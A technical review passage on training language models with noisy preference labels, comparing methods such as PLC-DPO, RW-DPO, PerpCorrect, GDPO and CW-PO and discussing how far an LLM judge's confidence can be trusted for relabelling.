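About 60% of PLC-DPO's average lead over DPO comes from HH-Golden. That dataset uses prompts from HH-RLHF but replaces the preferred responses with better ones, so it should contain few wrong labels. The large gain there probably comes more from how the method regularises training than from finding wrong labels.

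The tests with added flips are better evidence of correction. On Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k, PLC-DPO matched DPO when no flips were added. With 30% of labels flipped, it won 72.3% and 69.5% of comparisons with DPO trained on the same noisy labels, and ROPO won 69.3% and 68.7%. Replacing 30% of UltraFeedback pairs with pairs of equally scored responses also raised PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO, from 58.3% to 68.5%. RE-PO, which has no state for ties, reached 51.6% in the same test.

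In an ablation on UltraFeedback, the flipped state mattered much more than the tied state. Removing the flipped state lowered the average win rate from 59.0% to 51.6%, while removing the tied state lowered it only to 57.6%. Removing the warm-up and the confidence gate lowered it most, to 48.9%.

### RW-DPO: a price for distrust

RW-DPO (Luo et al., October 2026) estimates w separately for every pair and adds a penalty that is zero at w = 1. The penalty rises as w falls and then levels off, so the penalty for fully swapping a label is finite. Most labels keep a weight of exactly 1, unlike in PLC-DPO, which gives some weight to the opposite label for every pair.

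Training starts with plain DPO, then alternates between updating the weights and updating the model. Each margin is first divided by a robust estimate of the margins' spread to give z. Nothing is subtracted, so a negative z always means that the model disagrees with the label. A pair keeps w = 1 unless z falls below a cut of −c. Beyond the cut, the first update is

w = λ(1 + a) / [2a(1 + λ)], where a = tanh(|z|/2) and λ = e^c − 1

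With c = 0.85, λ is 1.34, and a pair at z = −2 gets a weight of 0.66. Later updates use a smaller λ for pairs that have already lost weight. A second setting determines whether a pair's weight can keep falling to 0 or stops above it. In the language-model experiments, the weight of a pair at z = −2 settles at 0.64, and no weight can fall below 0.54. RW-DPO can swap labels in principle, but in those experiments it only reduced the weights of pairs.

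Luo and colleagues first tested it in their simulated linear model. Errors in the table are distances from the true parameters, relative to the size of those parameters, averaged over flip rates from 10 to 40%. The last column comes from a separate test in which they flipped labels only on clear-cut comparisons.

| Method | Error, random flips | Error, flips tied to an irrelevant feature | Share of flagged labels that were flips |
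|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.632 | 0.666 | – |
| Noisy likelihood | 0.385 | 0.530 | – |
| Dropping the worst-fitting labels | 0.410 | 0.560 | 95% |
| PLC-DPO | 0.394 | 0.536 | 35% |
| RW-DPO | 0.381 | 0.526 | 91% |

RW-DPO has the lowest error in both columns, but the noisy likelihood, which uses a single flip rate for the whole dataset, is almost as good. Most of the improvement over DPO therefore comes from allowing for flipped labels at all. The tuning relied on clean validation labels, which a developer with noisy data may not have.

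The language-model test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs with some labels flipped at random. The table gives win rates after two epochs, as judged by a reward model, against DPO trained on the original labels.

| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO, true rate | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
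| rDPO, true rate | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Neither PLC-DPO nor RW-DPO seems to lose anything to flips. It is hard to credit this to accurate correction. At a 30% flip rate, RW-DPO flagged 18 pairs in 100, of which 9 were flips and 9 were clean, so 21 of the 30 flips kept their full weight. By the measurement of Luo and colleagues, PLC-DPO spread its correction evenly over flipped and clean pairs, and yet it performed just as well. (That measurement may be a little unfair, since it recomputed PLC-DPO's shares from the final model, which had trained on every label twice.)

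Accuracy on clean test preferences supports the same conclusion. With 30% of labels flipped, it was 61.2% for RW-DPO and 65.3% for plain DPO, even though the judge preferred RW-DPO's responses. Luo and colleagues note that down-weighting contradicted labels lets margins grow. Some of the gain may come from moving further from the starting model. RW-DPO's win rates were also flat only after two epochs. After one epoch, its win rate fell from 46.2% to 31.6% as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%.

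### What one label can reveal

A better model wouldn't make these flags reliable, because a single label contains too little information. The error rates that Luo and colleagues give for someone who knows the true preference come from a short derivation. If the better response truly wins with probability p, a clean label favours it with probability p, and a flipped one with probability 1 − p. With even odds of a flip, the best rule is to call a label flipped whenever it favours the worse response. The rule is wrong with probability 1 − p, or in terms of the true margin,

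1 / (1 + e^|m|)

The error rate is 10% for a 90% preference and rises to 50% for an even one. For 90% preferences, the chance of sorting 100 labels without a mistake is about 1 in 38,000, so finding every flip in a large dataset requires extreme margins.

Assuming even odds that a label is flipped is pessimistic, and a more realistic flip rate changes the best rule. Suppose 20% of labels are flipped, and p is the true probability that the favoured response is preferred. Treating every label that goes against the favoured response as flipped errs on a share 1 − p of labels, while trusting every label errs on 20%. Calling such labels flipped therefore reduces errors only when p is above 80%. At a 10% flip rate the threshold rises to 90%, so in a cleaner dataset the preference must be more one-sided before overruling a label makes sense. Graded weights suit this better than classifying each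 label as clean or flipped, because a label with a 31% chance of being right can keep a little influence.

The limit applies when there is only one annotation and no other evidence about how it was produced. A second label on the same pair helps. It also helps to know that the labeller is careless, which RE-PO uses, or that the pair is tiring to read, which FA-DPO uses, because either fact changes the prior probability that the label is wrong. An outside judge faces the same limit when deciding whether a label was flipped, but a judge who knows the true preference can replace the label without making that decision.

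### The risk of self-confirmation

All four methods use the model's own preferences, directly or through its training, as evidence about the labels. If the model learns the labelling errors, correct labels can therefore look suspicious and lose influence, which is probably what hurt Dr. DPO under length-dependent noise.

This is less of a threat when the flips are random. On the first pass, the model judges each pair before training on it, so its preference comes from the starting model and from other pairs, most of them correctly labelled. FA-DPO, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO rely on this in their warm-ups, which let the model learn the majority pattern before any correction starts.

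For a linear model, Luo and colleagues prove that RW-DPO finds the right direction and nearly all the flipped labels if preferences are strong enough and the starting fit already points almost the right way. This holds even when a fixed share of labels are flipped. They expect plain DPO to give a good enough start when flips are random and the features are symmetric, but they don't prove it. The proof covers a fixed number of rounds, doesn't show that extra rounds help, and doesn't cover the settings in the language-model runs.

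RW-DPO can fail if plain DPO, its starting point, learns the labellers' errors. Suppose labellers should reward accuracy but choose the longer answer whenever the two conflict, which happens on 30% of pairs. Every recorded label then agrees with the rule "longer is better". Plain DPO learns that rule, and because no label contradicts it, RW-DPO detects no errors to correct. The simulations with flips tied to an irrelevant feature show a milder version of this problem. At a 20% flip rate, the direction learned by DPO was 24° away from the true one. RW-DPO reduced this to 22°, compared with 9° for training on clean labels. At a 40% flip rate, both methods were nearly 60° off.

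Margins grow during training, and down-weighting makes them grow faster, so a fixed threshold on raw margins would flag more and more pairs. Standardising the margins, by dividing them by their spread, prevents this. It can't correct a wrong preference, because dividing a margin by a positive number leaves its sign unchanged.

*PLC-DPO* reports checks for self-confirmation. With 20% of labels randomly flipped, the average share given to "flipped" was 0.47 on the flipped pairs and 0.20 on the unmodified ones. A randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher share than a randomly chosen unmodified pair 73% of the time (chance is 50%). Extending the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training left this 73% unchanged, and the first fifth of training supplied only 1.9% of the total correction, so early mistakes don't appear to compound. On 8,000 held-out pairs, the share given to "flipped" also predicted where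 a separate reward model would disagree with the label, scoring 78% on the same measure. That reward model was also the main judge of the win rates, so both results could share its biases.

Another of the paper's tests, which flipped labels on what it calls hard pairs, went badly. At a 5% flip rate, a flipped pair outranked an unmodified one only 29% of the time, far worse than chance. The average share given to "flipped" was 0.07 on the flipped pairs and 0.28 on the rest. The ranking was still slightly below chance at a 20% flip rate and reached only 59% at 30%. The paper doesn't explain this, but one possibility is that the model already ranked many of these pairs the wrong way, so flipping the label made it agree with the model. The method would then be confirming the model's own errors on the pairs where correction would be most useful. *PLC-DPO* acknowledges more generally in its limitations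 that the margin can mislead when the model and its frozen copy share systematic errors.

A more principled approach chooses the weights by their effect on something other than the noisy labels. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, train at two nested levels. The inner level trains the language model on weighted noisy pairs, and the outer level adjusts the weights so that the resulting model does well on a separate objective. They prove that if the outer objective uses clean preferences, the best weights recover exactly what DPO would have learned from clean labels. In the running example, labels for the better response need 3.16 times the weight of labels against it, which turns the recorded odds of 74 to 26 into the true odds of 9 to 1.

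The developer lacks clean preferences, so the practical version uses a consistency test instead. It translates each prompt from English to Chinese and back, then adjusts the weights so that the model prefers the same response under both wordings, with the model's own confident verdicts as targets. Qu and colleagues report improvements over several DPO baselines on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues, with larger gains at medium and high rates of random flips. This is plausible for random noise, because a memorised flip may depend on the exact wording of its prompt, while a general preference stays the same when the prompt is reworded. But a learned bias towards long answers also stays the same, so a model can be consistent across translations and still be wrong. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers an outer objective built on clean preferences rather than the consistency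 test.

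## Swapping, removing and reweighting pairs by a judge's confidence

The methods described so far use the noisy labels and the model being trained as evidence. Confidence-based relabelling adds a judge's assessment of each pair.

### Turning a judge's answer into a probability

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* measures a judge's confidence in a typical way. It gives PaLM 2-L the prompt and both responses, numbered (1) and (2), and ends the input where the verdict should come. The model's probabilities for "(1)" and "(2)", rescaled to add up to 1, are its confidence in each response. A second run reverses the order of the responses, and averaging the two runs reduces any bias towards one position. If these probabilities aren't available, a developer can ask the judge several times and count the verdicts. A reward model scores each response separately,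 so its confidence is σ of the difference between the scores.

Averaging a judge's probabilities across the two presentation orders can understate its confidence. Suppose that, without position bias, the judge would give a response a 90% chance of being the better one, which is 2.2 in log-odds. Position bias adds 2 to the log-odds when the response is shown first and subtracts 2 when it is shown second. The judge then gives it 98.5% in first place and 55% in second, which average to 77%. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 90%.

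The judge assigns a probability c to the recorded winner. If c is 0.1, the judge is 90% confident in the response the labeller rejected. The judge shouldn't see the label, so that its verdict and the label are separate pieces of evidence.

### Five treatments

With ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) for the plain DPO loss on the recorded label, the options are:

| Treatment | Loss on the pair | Effect on a pair trained alone |
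|---|---|---|
| Keep | ℓ(m) | Margin grows without limit |
| Remove | 0 | None |
| Swap | ℓ(−m) | Margin falls without limit |
| Soften | cℓ(m) + (1 − c)ℓ(−m) | Margin settles at log(c/(1 − c)) |
| Reweight | wℓ(m), with w above 0 | Margin still grows, with a weaker pull |

Setting ε = 1 − c in the cDPO loss gives the "soften" row exactly, so a soft label is label smoothing with a separate ε for each pair. The gradient weight is c − σ(m). Ordinary cDPO keeps ε below one half, so it can limit the margin but never reverse it, while a soft label can also reverse it when c is below one half. At c = 0.1, for example, ε is 0.9, and training stops when the model gives the recorded winner a 10% chance. Soft labels also work for IPO, where the target for the change in log-odds becomes (2c − 1)/(2β).

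### When to swap

Swapping a pair whenever the judge disagrees with the label (c below 0.5) ignores the evidence that the label itself provides.

Before looking at the label, the odds that a careful labeller would pick the recorded winner are c/(1 − c). If a careful labeller would pick it, the record names it with probability 1 − η. If not, the record names it only through a flip, with probability η. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of these two probabilities, so the odds that the label is right are

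(1 − η)/η × c/(1 − c)

This assumes that the judge is calibrated and that flips occur independently of the judge's errors. A swap reduces the expected number of errors only if the odds are below 1, which means c < η. The judge's confidence in the other response must therefore exceed the reliability of the labels, so with 20% flips it must be above 80%.

The table gives the probability that the recorded label is right.

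| Judge's c | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 32% | 17% | 11% | 7% |
| 0.10 | 50% | 31% | 21% | 14% |
| 0.20 | 69% | 50% | 37% | 27% |
| 0.35 | 83% | 68% | 56% | 45% |
| 0.50 | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| 0.80 | 97% | 94% | 90% | 86% |

Swapping labels at the wrong threshold can increase the error rate. Suppose a calibrated judge's confidence in its own verdicts is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, so it is right 75% of the time. If 20% of the labels are flipped, swapping pairs with c below 0.5 makes every label match the judge's verdict and raises the error rate from 20% to 25%. Swapping only pairs with c below 0.2 lowers the error rate to 16%.

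Removing every pair where the judge and the label disagree lowers the error rate further, to 7.7%. It also discards 35% of the data, and 57% of the discarded labels were right.

The threshold depends on the flip rate, which developers rarely know. Someone who assumes 40% when the true rate is 20% will swap pairs at c = 0.3, although 63% of their labels are right. Underestimating the rate is safer because it leaves some flips in place but doesn't add errors on balance.

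### Fewer errors can still mean a worse fit

In the running example, a calibrated judge gives the better response a 90% chance of being preferred, so c is 0.9 for the 74 labels in its favour and 0.1 for the 26 against it. The threshold rule swaps all 26. This corrects 18 wrong labels but makes the 8 honest minority verdicts wrong, so the number of wrong labels falls from 20 to 10. All 100 labels now favour the better response, and the model learns a preference of 100% instead of 90%.

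Let t be the probability that the label is right, calculated from the odds above. It is 97% for the 74 labels and 31% for the 26. The treatments then lead to these preferences when the model averages over comparable pairs:

| Treatment | Preference learned |
|---|---|
| Keep every label | 74% |
| Swap or remove when c is below 0.2 | 100% |
| Soften with c or with t | 90% |
| Reweight by c | 96% |
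| Reweight by t | 90% |

RE-PO uses the same formula for t, but with the trained model's own confidence in place of the judge's. Softening with c works as well as softening with t here because the judge's confidence already reflects the true preference. A less informed judge might be only 60% confident where the label is 80% reliable. If the judge and the label agree, t is 86%, and a soft label of 60% would discard most of the labeller's information.

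### Reward-model ensembles

Wang and colleagues use an early version of relabelling, swapping or softening the labels of pairs with the lowest average gaps across their ten reward models. Their comparison with GPT-4 supports swapping the very lowest-ranked pairs, which would raise agreement from 16.4% to about 84%. For pairs with gaps near zero, swapping would lower agreement from 54.4% to about 46%, so softening makes more sense.

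These judges learned from the same labels they are checking, which changes the threshold. An ensemble that averages over comparable pairs gives the better response in the running example a score of 74%, because flipped labels have already pulled its scores towards 50%. The 20% threshold therefore becomes 32%, or an average gap of −0.75. The problem is worse if the ensemble has memorised some of the labels, because its score for a pair then partly repeats the label being checked. Training each model on one part of the data and using it to score another part would avoid this.

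### PerpCorrect: swapping by perplexity

*Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences* (Kong, Xu et al., NeurIPS 2024) builds its judge from a handful of trusted labels. Its method, PerpCorrect, uses perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a model. PerpCorrect takes the log-perplexity of the chosen response, which is its average negative log-probability per token, and subtracts that of the rejected response. A high difference means that the chosen response is less likely under the model than the rejected one, which makes the label suspect.

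An untrained judge is no use here, because the differences for clean and flipped pairs overlap almost completely around zero. PerpCorrect separates them in four steps:

1. Train a copy of the starting model with DPO on about 50 clean pairs.
2. Compute the difference for every noisy pair and fit two bell curves to the results, one for clean labels and one for flips. Exchanging two responses reverses the sign of the difference, so the curves are mirror images. The fit also estimates the flip rate.
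3. Take the pairs at the two extremes, swap those that look flipped, and train the copy again with these pairs added. Repeat with a growing share of the data.
4. Swap every pair whose difference lies above the point where the two curves cross.

The crossing point turns out to be the threshold derived above. If the curves have centres at −a and a and a standard deviation of s, they cross at

(s²/2a) · log((1 − η)/η)

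With 20% flips, this is 0.69s²/a, which is above zero. The judge must find the rejected response clearly more likely than the chosen one, and at the crossing point c equals η. (One passage in the paper describes the threshold the other way round, with low differences marking the flips, but this contradicts its own definition.)

The area where the curves overlap estimates how many errors remain after swapping. PerpCorrect uses this estimate to choose the best round of training, and a developer who then trains with cDPO or rDPO can also use it to set ε.

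Kong and colleagues randomly flipped labels in Golden HH, the version of HH-RLHF with improved preferred responses, and in OASST1, which contains conversations from the OpenAssistant project. The scores are win rates on test data, which the paper calls reward accuracy.

| Method | 10% flips | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Golden HH, Llama 2 7B** | | | | |
| DPO | 92.5% | 82.6% | 68.5% | 53.2% |
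| cDPO | 96.0% | 90.9% | 83.2% | 65.6% |
| rDPO | 96.7% | 95.2% | 93.9% | 90.5% |
| PerpCorrect, then DPO | 97.5% | 96.2% | 95.5% | 94.9% |
| PerpCorrect, then cDPO | 98.1% | 97.3% | 95.0% | 88.4% |
| PerpCorrect, then rDPO | 96.0% | 95.0% | 94.8% | 95.7% |
| **OASST1, phi-2** | | | | |
| DPO | 66.9% | 62.6% | 58.4% | 52.4% |
| cDPO | 67.3% | 61.4% | 54.9% | 49.2% |
| rDPO | 64.0% | 59.5% | 56.5% | 45.2% |
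| PerpCorrect, then DPO | 71.3% | 69.0% | 68.3% | 68.5% |

On Golden HH, rDPO comes within about 1.5 points of PerpCorrect with up to 30% of labels flipped, without changing any labels. On OASST1, rDPO does worse than plain DPO at every flip rate, while PerpCorrect loses less than three points as the flip rate rises from 10% to 40%. The OASST1 result is the stronger evidence for relabelling. Golden HH is probably an easy test for a judge, since its improved responses are likely to share a recognisable style.

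Adding a robust loss after the swaps gives mixed results. rDPO lowers the score on Golden HH at every flip rate except 40%, and cDPO helps only at 10% and 20%. One reason may be that swapping changes the noise. The original flips were uniform, but the remaining errors are mostly on pairs that the judge couldn't separate, so a single flip rate ε no longer describes them.

PerpCorrect's performance depends heavily on the number of clean pairs. On Golden HH with 40% of labels flipped, it scored 81.4% with 10 clean pairs, 94.2% with 30 and 96.0% with 200. With 10 or 20 pairs, it did worse than rDPO. It also takes much more computation, because each round scores the whole dataset and retrains a model as large as the final one. The benefit was smaller with PPO than with DPO. PerpCorrect was slightly worse than uncorrected PPO at 10% flips (96.4% against 96.6%) and about seven points better at 40%.

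### Soft labels and geometric averaging

Swapping reduces the judge's confidence to a yes or no. Soft labels preserve the confidence, but in the PaLM 2 experiments described earlier, models trained using cDPO with soft labels wrote much worse plans than those trained with plain DPO, even though they predicted preferences better. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* proposes GDPO, or geometric DPO, to avoid this problem.

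Let p be the judge's probability for the response it favours, which counts as the chosen one from here on. GDPO replaces the probability of the chosen response in the DPO loss with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities, π(chosen)^p · π(rejected)^(1−p), and uses the opposite weights for the rejected response. Most of this cancels, leaving

−log σ((2p − 1)m)

GDPO's gradient weight is (2p − 1) · σ(−(2p − 1)m). When p is 50%, this is zero at any margin m, so the pair has no effect on GDPO training. cDPO would pull the pair's margin back to zero, which uses training effort to make two equally good responses equally likely.

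The table compares gradient weights when the judge is 70% confident in the chosen response. Each column is a probability that the model being trained gives to that response. The last row shows the weighting used by CW-DPO, which is described below.

| Loss | 10% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| cDPO with a soft label | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.29 |
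| GDPO | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| CW-DPO | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

At the start of training, when every margin is zero, the three methods that use the judge's confidence are identical for the same β. They diverge as the margin grows. cDPO stops increasing the margin once the model's preference reaches the judge's 70%, while the other two keep increasing it. GDPO therefore uses confidence to weight each pair, and the preference it learns can be far stronger than the judge's. On most datasets, GDPO also uses a β of 0.3 instead of 0.1 to make up for the smaller gradients. This favours pairs with confident labels.

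On plans for everyday tasks, GDPO's responses beat PaLM 2-L's in 85.5% of comparisons, compared with 83.2% for DPO and 76.0% for cDPO. Against GPT-4's plans, GDPO won 72.4% of comparisons, about six points more than DPO. DPO used the same judge's verdicts but only which response won, so comparing the two methods isolates the value of the judge's confidence. The gains were smaller on the original HH-RLHF and Reddit pairs. Most of the judge's labels there were either close to 50% or above 95%, and soft labels help less when few pairs fall between these extremes.

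The paper also tests random flips on the planning data, again measuring wins over PaLM 2-L:

| Added flips | DPO | cDPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| 10% | 83.0% | 73.4% | 84.3% |
| 20% | 81.5% | 71.7% | 82.8% |
| 30% | 79.6% | 70.6% | 81.1% |

GDPO loses 4.4 points between no flips and 30% flips, more than the 3.6 that DPO loses. The paper concludes that GDPO mitigates the noise because it scores highest in every row, but GDPO also starts higher. Its lead under noise is about 1.5 points, and the sampling error on each figure is almost as large, with one training run per setting and 861 test prompts.

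The design also provides little evidence about repairing human labels. Each flip reverses the soft label itself, so a pair that the judge scored at 90% enters training at 10%. This simulates a judge that is sometimes confidently wrong. A test of relabelling would have to flip the recorded labels and leave the judge's confidence unchanged.

### CW-PO: labelling the pairs that people haven't

A more recent method uses the judge for a different job. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, start with a small set of human labels and a larger set of pairs without labels. Their method, confidence-weighted preference optimization or CW-PO, has three steps:

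1. Train a small language model as a reward model on the human labels, by default 30% of the dataset.
2. Use it to choose a winner in each remaining pair, and set c = σ(gap), where the gap is the winner's score minus the loser's.
3. Train the larger model on those pairs, giving each a weight of C = 2c − 1.

C is zero when the judge is undecided and approaches 1 as it becomes certain. Three losses can use it, where d is the change in log-odds before multiplying by β:

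- CW-DPO: C · ℓ(m)
- CW-IPO: C · (d − 1/(2β))²
- CW-rDPO: C · [(1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

The paper prints a minus sign in front of the IPO version, presumably by mistake, since minimising that loss would drive d away from its target. In CW-rDPO, ε is 0.1 for every pair, even though a calibrated judge's error rate would range from 0 to 50% depending on its confidence.

CW-PO has no use for the swap threshold. Its pairs have no human labels, so the judge's verdict is the only evidence, and c is never below 0.5. A developer who already has human labels on every pair would discard evidence by replacing them with CW-PO's. Combining both through the odds formula would be the natural extension, but Afzali and colleagues compare human labels with the judge's labels and don't combine them on the same pair.

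A small judge can compete with human labellers. The judge from the earlier calculation, with confidence spread evenly between 50% and 100%, is wrong on 25% of pairs, but weighting by C reduces its errors to 16.7% of the total weight. If 20% of human labels are flipped uniformly at random, the judge's weighted labels contain less noise, although the uneven weights reduce precision about as much as losing a quarter of the pairs. Only 7.5% of its most confident 30% of verdicts are wrong.

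The main experiments used OPT-125M to label data for OPT-13B, and Qwen2.5-0.5B to label data for Qwen2.5-14B. The table gives average scores over HH-RLHF, Reddit summaries and UltraFeedback. Each score is the share of test prompts on which a separate reward model rated the tuned model's response above the response from the same model before preference tuning. "Weak labels" is an earlier method by Tao and Li, which uses a small model's labels without weighting them.

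| Loss | Larger model | Human labels | Weak labels | CW-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | OPT-13B | 58.4% | 57.9% | 60.3% |
| IPO | OPT-13B | 58.3% | 57.9% | 61.5% |
| rDPO | OPT-13B | 56.3% | 55.5% | 62.7% |
| DPO | Qwen2.5-14B | 73.7% | 74.8% | 75.6% |
| IPO | Qwen2.5-14B | 74.6% | 73.7% | 77.2% |
| rDPO | Qwen2.5-14B | 73.5% | 74.6% | 77.3% |

CW-PO leads in every row and beats human labels by about 3.3 points on average. When GPT-4 judged the final responses, CW-PO also had the highest average in all six combinations. In a separate comparison with smaller models, CW-DPO used 30% of the human labels and beat DPO trained on all of them, by 2.4 points with OPT-1.3B and 5.5 points with Qwen2.5-7B.

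CW-PO's lead over unweighted weak labels doesn't all come from confidence, because the two methods train their small models differently. CW-PO's judge agreed with human labels on 64.8% of pairs on average, compared with 54.9% for the other method's judge. A preliminary experiment isolates the effect of confidence better because it uses the same judge throughout. Keeping only the 30% of pairs where the judge was most confident raised the average score from 66.7% to 70.0% with OPT-1.3B, and from 60.8% to 66.9% with Qwen2.5-7B. Weighting pairs by confidence averaged 72.3% across both models, compared with 68.5% for filtering, and doesn't require choosing a cutoff.

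The form of the weight also matters. With Qwen, weighting pairs by c, which still gives an undecided pair half the weight of a certain one, scored 69.4%, while weighting them by 2c − 1 scored 72.7%.

The lead over human labels is less secure. Each result comes from a single training run, and the paper's baselines vary between tables. Qwen2.5-7B trained on human labels for HH-RLHF scores 61.8% in one table and 71.1% in another, a larger difference than almost any lead that CW-PO achieves. The larger models also begin with supervised training on the chosen responses, which the judge picks for CW-PO and people pick for the human baseline. If the scores compare each model with its own starting point, a weaker start would make the improvement look larger. A direct comparison of responses from Qwen2.5-7B avoids this problem. In that comparison, CW-DPO beat the model trained on human labels on more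 than half of the prompts in each of the four test sets.

A weight can stay between 0 and 1 no matter how often the judge is wrong, yet Afzali and colleagues call theirs well calibrated because it stays in that range. In one of their examples, a user wants to avoid paying taxes and both responses are nonsense about downloading something, but the judge gave the pair a weight of 0.9999.

CW-PO also depends on the judge having been trained on similar responses. In one test, Qwen2.5-3B generated new pairs during training, and the small judge labelled them. CW-DPO scored 55.1% on HH-RLHF, compared with 85.3% for DPO using an off-the-shelf reward model of about the same size. The small judge had been trained on a fixed set of older responses, which looked quite different from the new ones.

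Flaws in the human labels used to train the judge also affect the larger model. When 80% of the judge's training pairs were about harmlessness and 20% about helpfulness, the larger model's helpfulness score was 3.1 points lower than with an even split. The reverse mixture lowered its harmlessness score by 4.4 points. Afzali and colleagues also added labels that favoured harmful responses, choosing pairs with large reward gaps. As the share of these labels rose from 5% to 20%, CW-DPO's harmlessness score fell from 69.3% to 65.1%. With unweighted weak labels, the score fell further, from 70.1% to 62.2%, so weighting by confidence reduced the drop but didn't prevent it.

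## How far a judge's confidence can be trusted

The threshold for swapping a label is set as if the judge's confidence matched its accuracy. When 20% of labels are flipped, a swap makes sense if the judge is more than 80% sure the label is wrong, provided that such verdicts are right more than 80% of the time. Language models used as judges are often less accurate than that. Human checks on a sample of pairs can show where the judge is overconfident, and can sometimes be used to correct its confidence.

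### Where the number comes from

The measure of confidence that takes the least compute is the token probability, which is the probability the judge assigns to the label of the response it picks. A developer who can't see these probabilities can run the judge several times and count the verdicts, or prompt it for a number, such as its probability that A is better.

Repeated runs measure how stable a judge's verdicts are. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) distinguishes this stability from systematic bias, sensitivity to the prompt's wording and disagreement between judges. A judge that always favours the longer response will give the same verdict on every run, and so look certain, even when the longer response is worse.

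The order of the responses can bias a judge's verdict. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested judges from four families of open models and found that 55.4% of verdicts changed when the order was reversed. If the two verdicts were independent random draws with the same probabilities, at most 50% would change, so position must be influencing these judges.

A vote of several judges helps if they make different mistakes. When three judges with independent errors are each right 75% of the time, their unanimous verdicts are right 96% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, unanimity adds nothing. Judges probably share some mistakes. Awuni and colleagues found that judges from every model family favoured responses from their own family's models, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, and that changing the panel's composition changed 18.5% of outcomes.

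How the judge is asked also matters. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score each response separately from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different values, so 59.8% of pairs tied. When it compared the responses directly, only 3.9% tied. *The Coin Flip Judge?* warns that judges often name a winner when their own scores show little difference, so a forced choice can overstate the evidence. Still, GPT-5's direct verdicts were better than guessing, as they were right 78.5% of the time on pairs where its scores tied and the reference labels favoured one response.

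### Calibration and ranking

Calibration error measures the gap between a judge's confidence and its accuracy. Researchers usually sort verdicts into bins by confidence, then average the gap over the bins. Ranking is a separate property that describes whether more confident verdicts are right more often. The usual score for ranking, called AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence gives an expected score of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

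A judge that is right on 75% of pairs and always reports 75% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone decide which labels to swap. Another judge might report 99% for verdicts that are right 90% of the time and 97% for verdicts that are right 60% of the time. Its confidence is much too high but ranks the verdicts well, and a developer with some verified pairs can convert it into accurate probabilities. Removing the least reliable tenth of a dataset requires only a good ranking. Swap thresholds and soft labels use the confidence value itself, so they also need calibration.

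*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) compared several measures of a judge's confidence against human preferences. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, on MT-bench. "Simulated annotators" means running the judge five times with different examples of human verdicts in the prompt and measuring how often the runs agree.

| Measure of confidence | Accuracy of verdicts | Calibration error | Ranking score |
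|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, one order | 75.2% | 0.234 | 0.704 |
| Stated number | 75.2% | 0.114 | 0.450 |
| Agreement between the two orders | 76.6% | 0.204 | 0.679 |
| Token probability, average of both orders | 76.6% | 0.174 | 0.777 |
| Agreement over five samples | 83.7% | 0.212 | 0.464 |
| Simulated annotators | – | 0.182 | 0.600 |

The confidence a judge states has the lowest calibration error but the worst ranking. Its ranking score stayed between 0.45 and 0.50 for all four judges on all three main benchmarks, so it was no better than chance at picking out wrong verdicts. Landesberg found that asking GPT-5 for a probability gave a calibration error of 0.12, compared with 0.27 for token probabilities. The lower error doesn't necessarily mean the stated probability is better at picking out wrong verdicts, because a number that barely varies can also have a low calibration error.

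The accuracy of the repeated samples is hard to explain. When a judge answers with a single letter, the majority of five samples should usually match its most probable letter. The sampled runs may have differed in some other way, so that row is a less reliable comparison.

A judge's token probabilities rank its verdicts by likely correctness fairly well here, but they are much too high. Badshah and colleagues accepted verdicts at a nominal 90% confidence. On MT-bench, between 81% and 95% of verdicts passed this cutoff, and 18–25% of those were wrong. A developer who swapped labels using such a cutoff would be relying on verdicts about as accurate as the labels in a dataset with 20% flips.

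### Confident contradictions

The clearest evidence against trusting token probabilities as a measure of confidence comes from search. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave four small open models a query and two passages, one of which human assessors had graded as more relevant. Each model had to choose between the passages twice, once in each order. The models contradicted themselves on between 24% and 45% of pairs, and in about three quarters of those cases they were more than 95% confident both times.

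Confidence was also high when the verdicts agreed but were wrong. On one of the two datasets, excluding contradictory pairs, Gemma-3-4B's average confidence was 0.979 for correct verdicts and 0.964 for incorrect ones. The gap was similarly small for the other models, and Yu and colleagues conclude that confidence isn't a useful sign of reliability.

That conclusion only partly carries over to chat responses. Judges are overconfident there too. Qwen2.5-7B was right on 73.1% of the MT-bench pairs, and an average confidence of about 97% would produce its calibration error of 0.239. Contradictory verdicts are also common among judges of model responses. But we can learn little about ranking from two averages close to 1. If every correct verdict had a confidence of exactly 0.979 and every incorrect one 0.964, the ranking would be perfect. One-order token probabilities were still useful for ranking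 on the three main benchmarks in *SCOPE*, with scores of 0.66 to 0.80.

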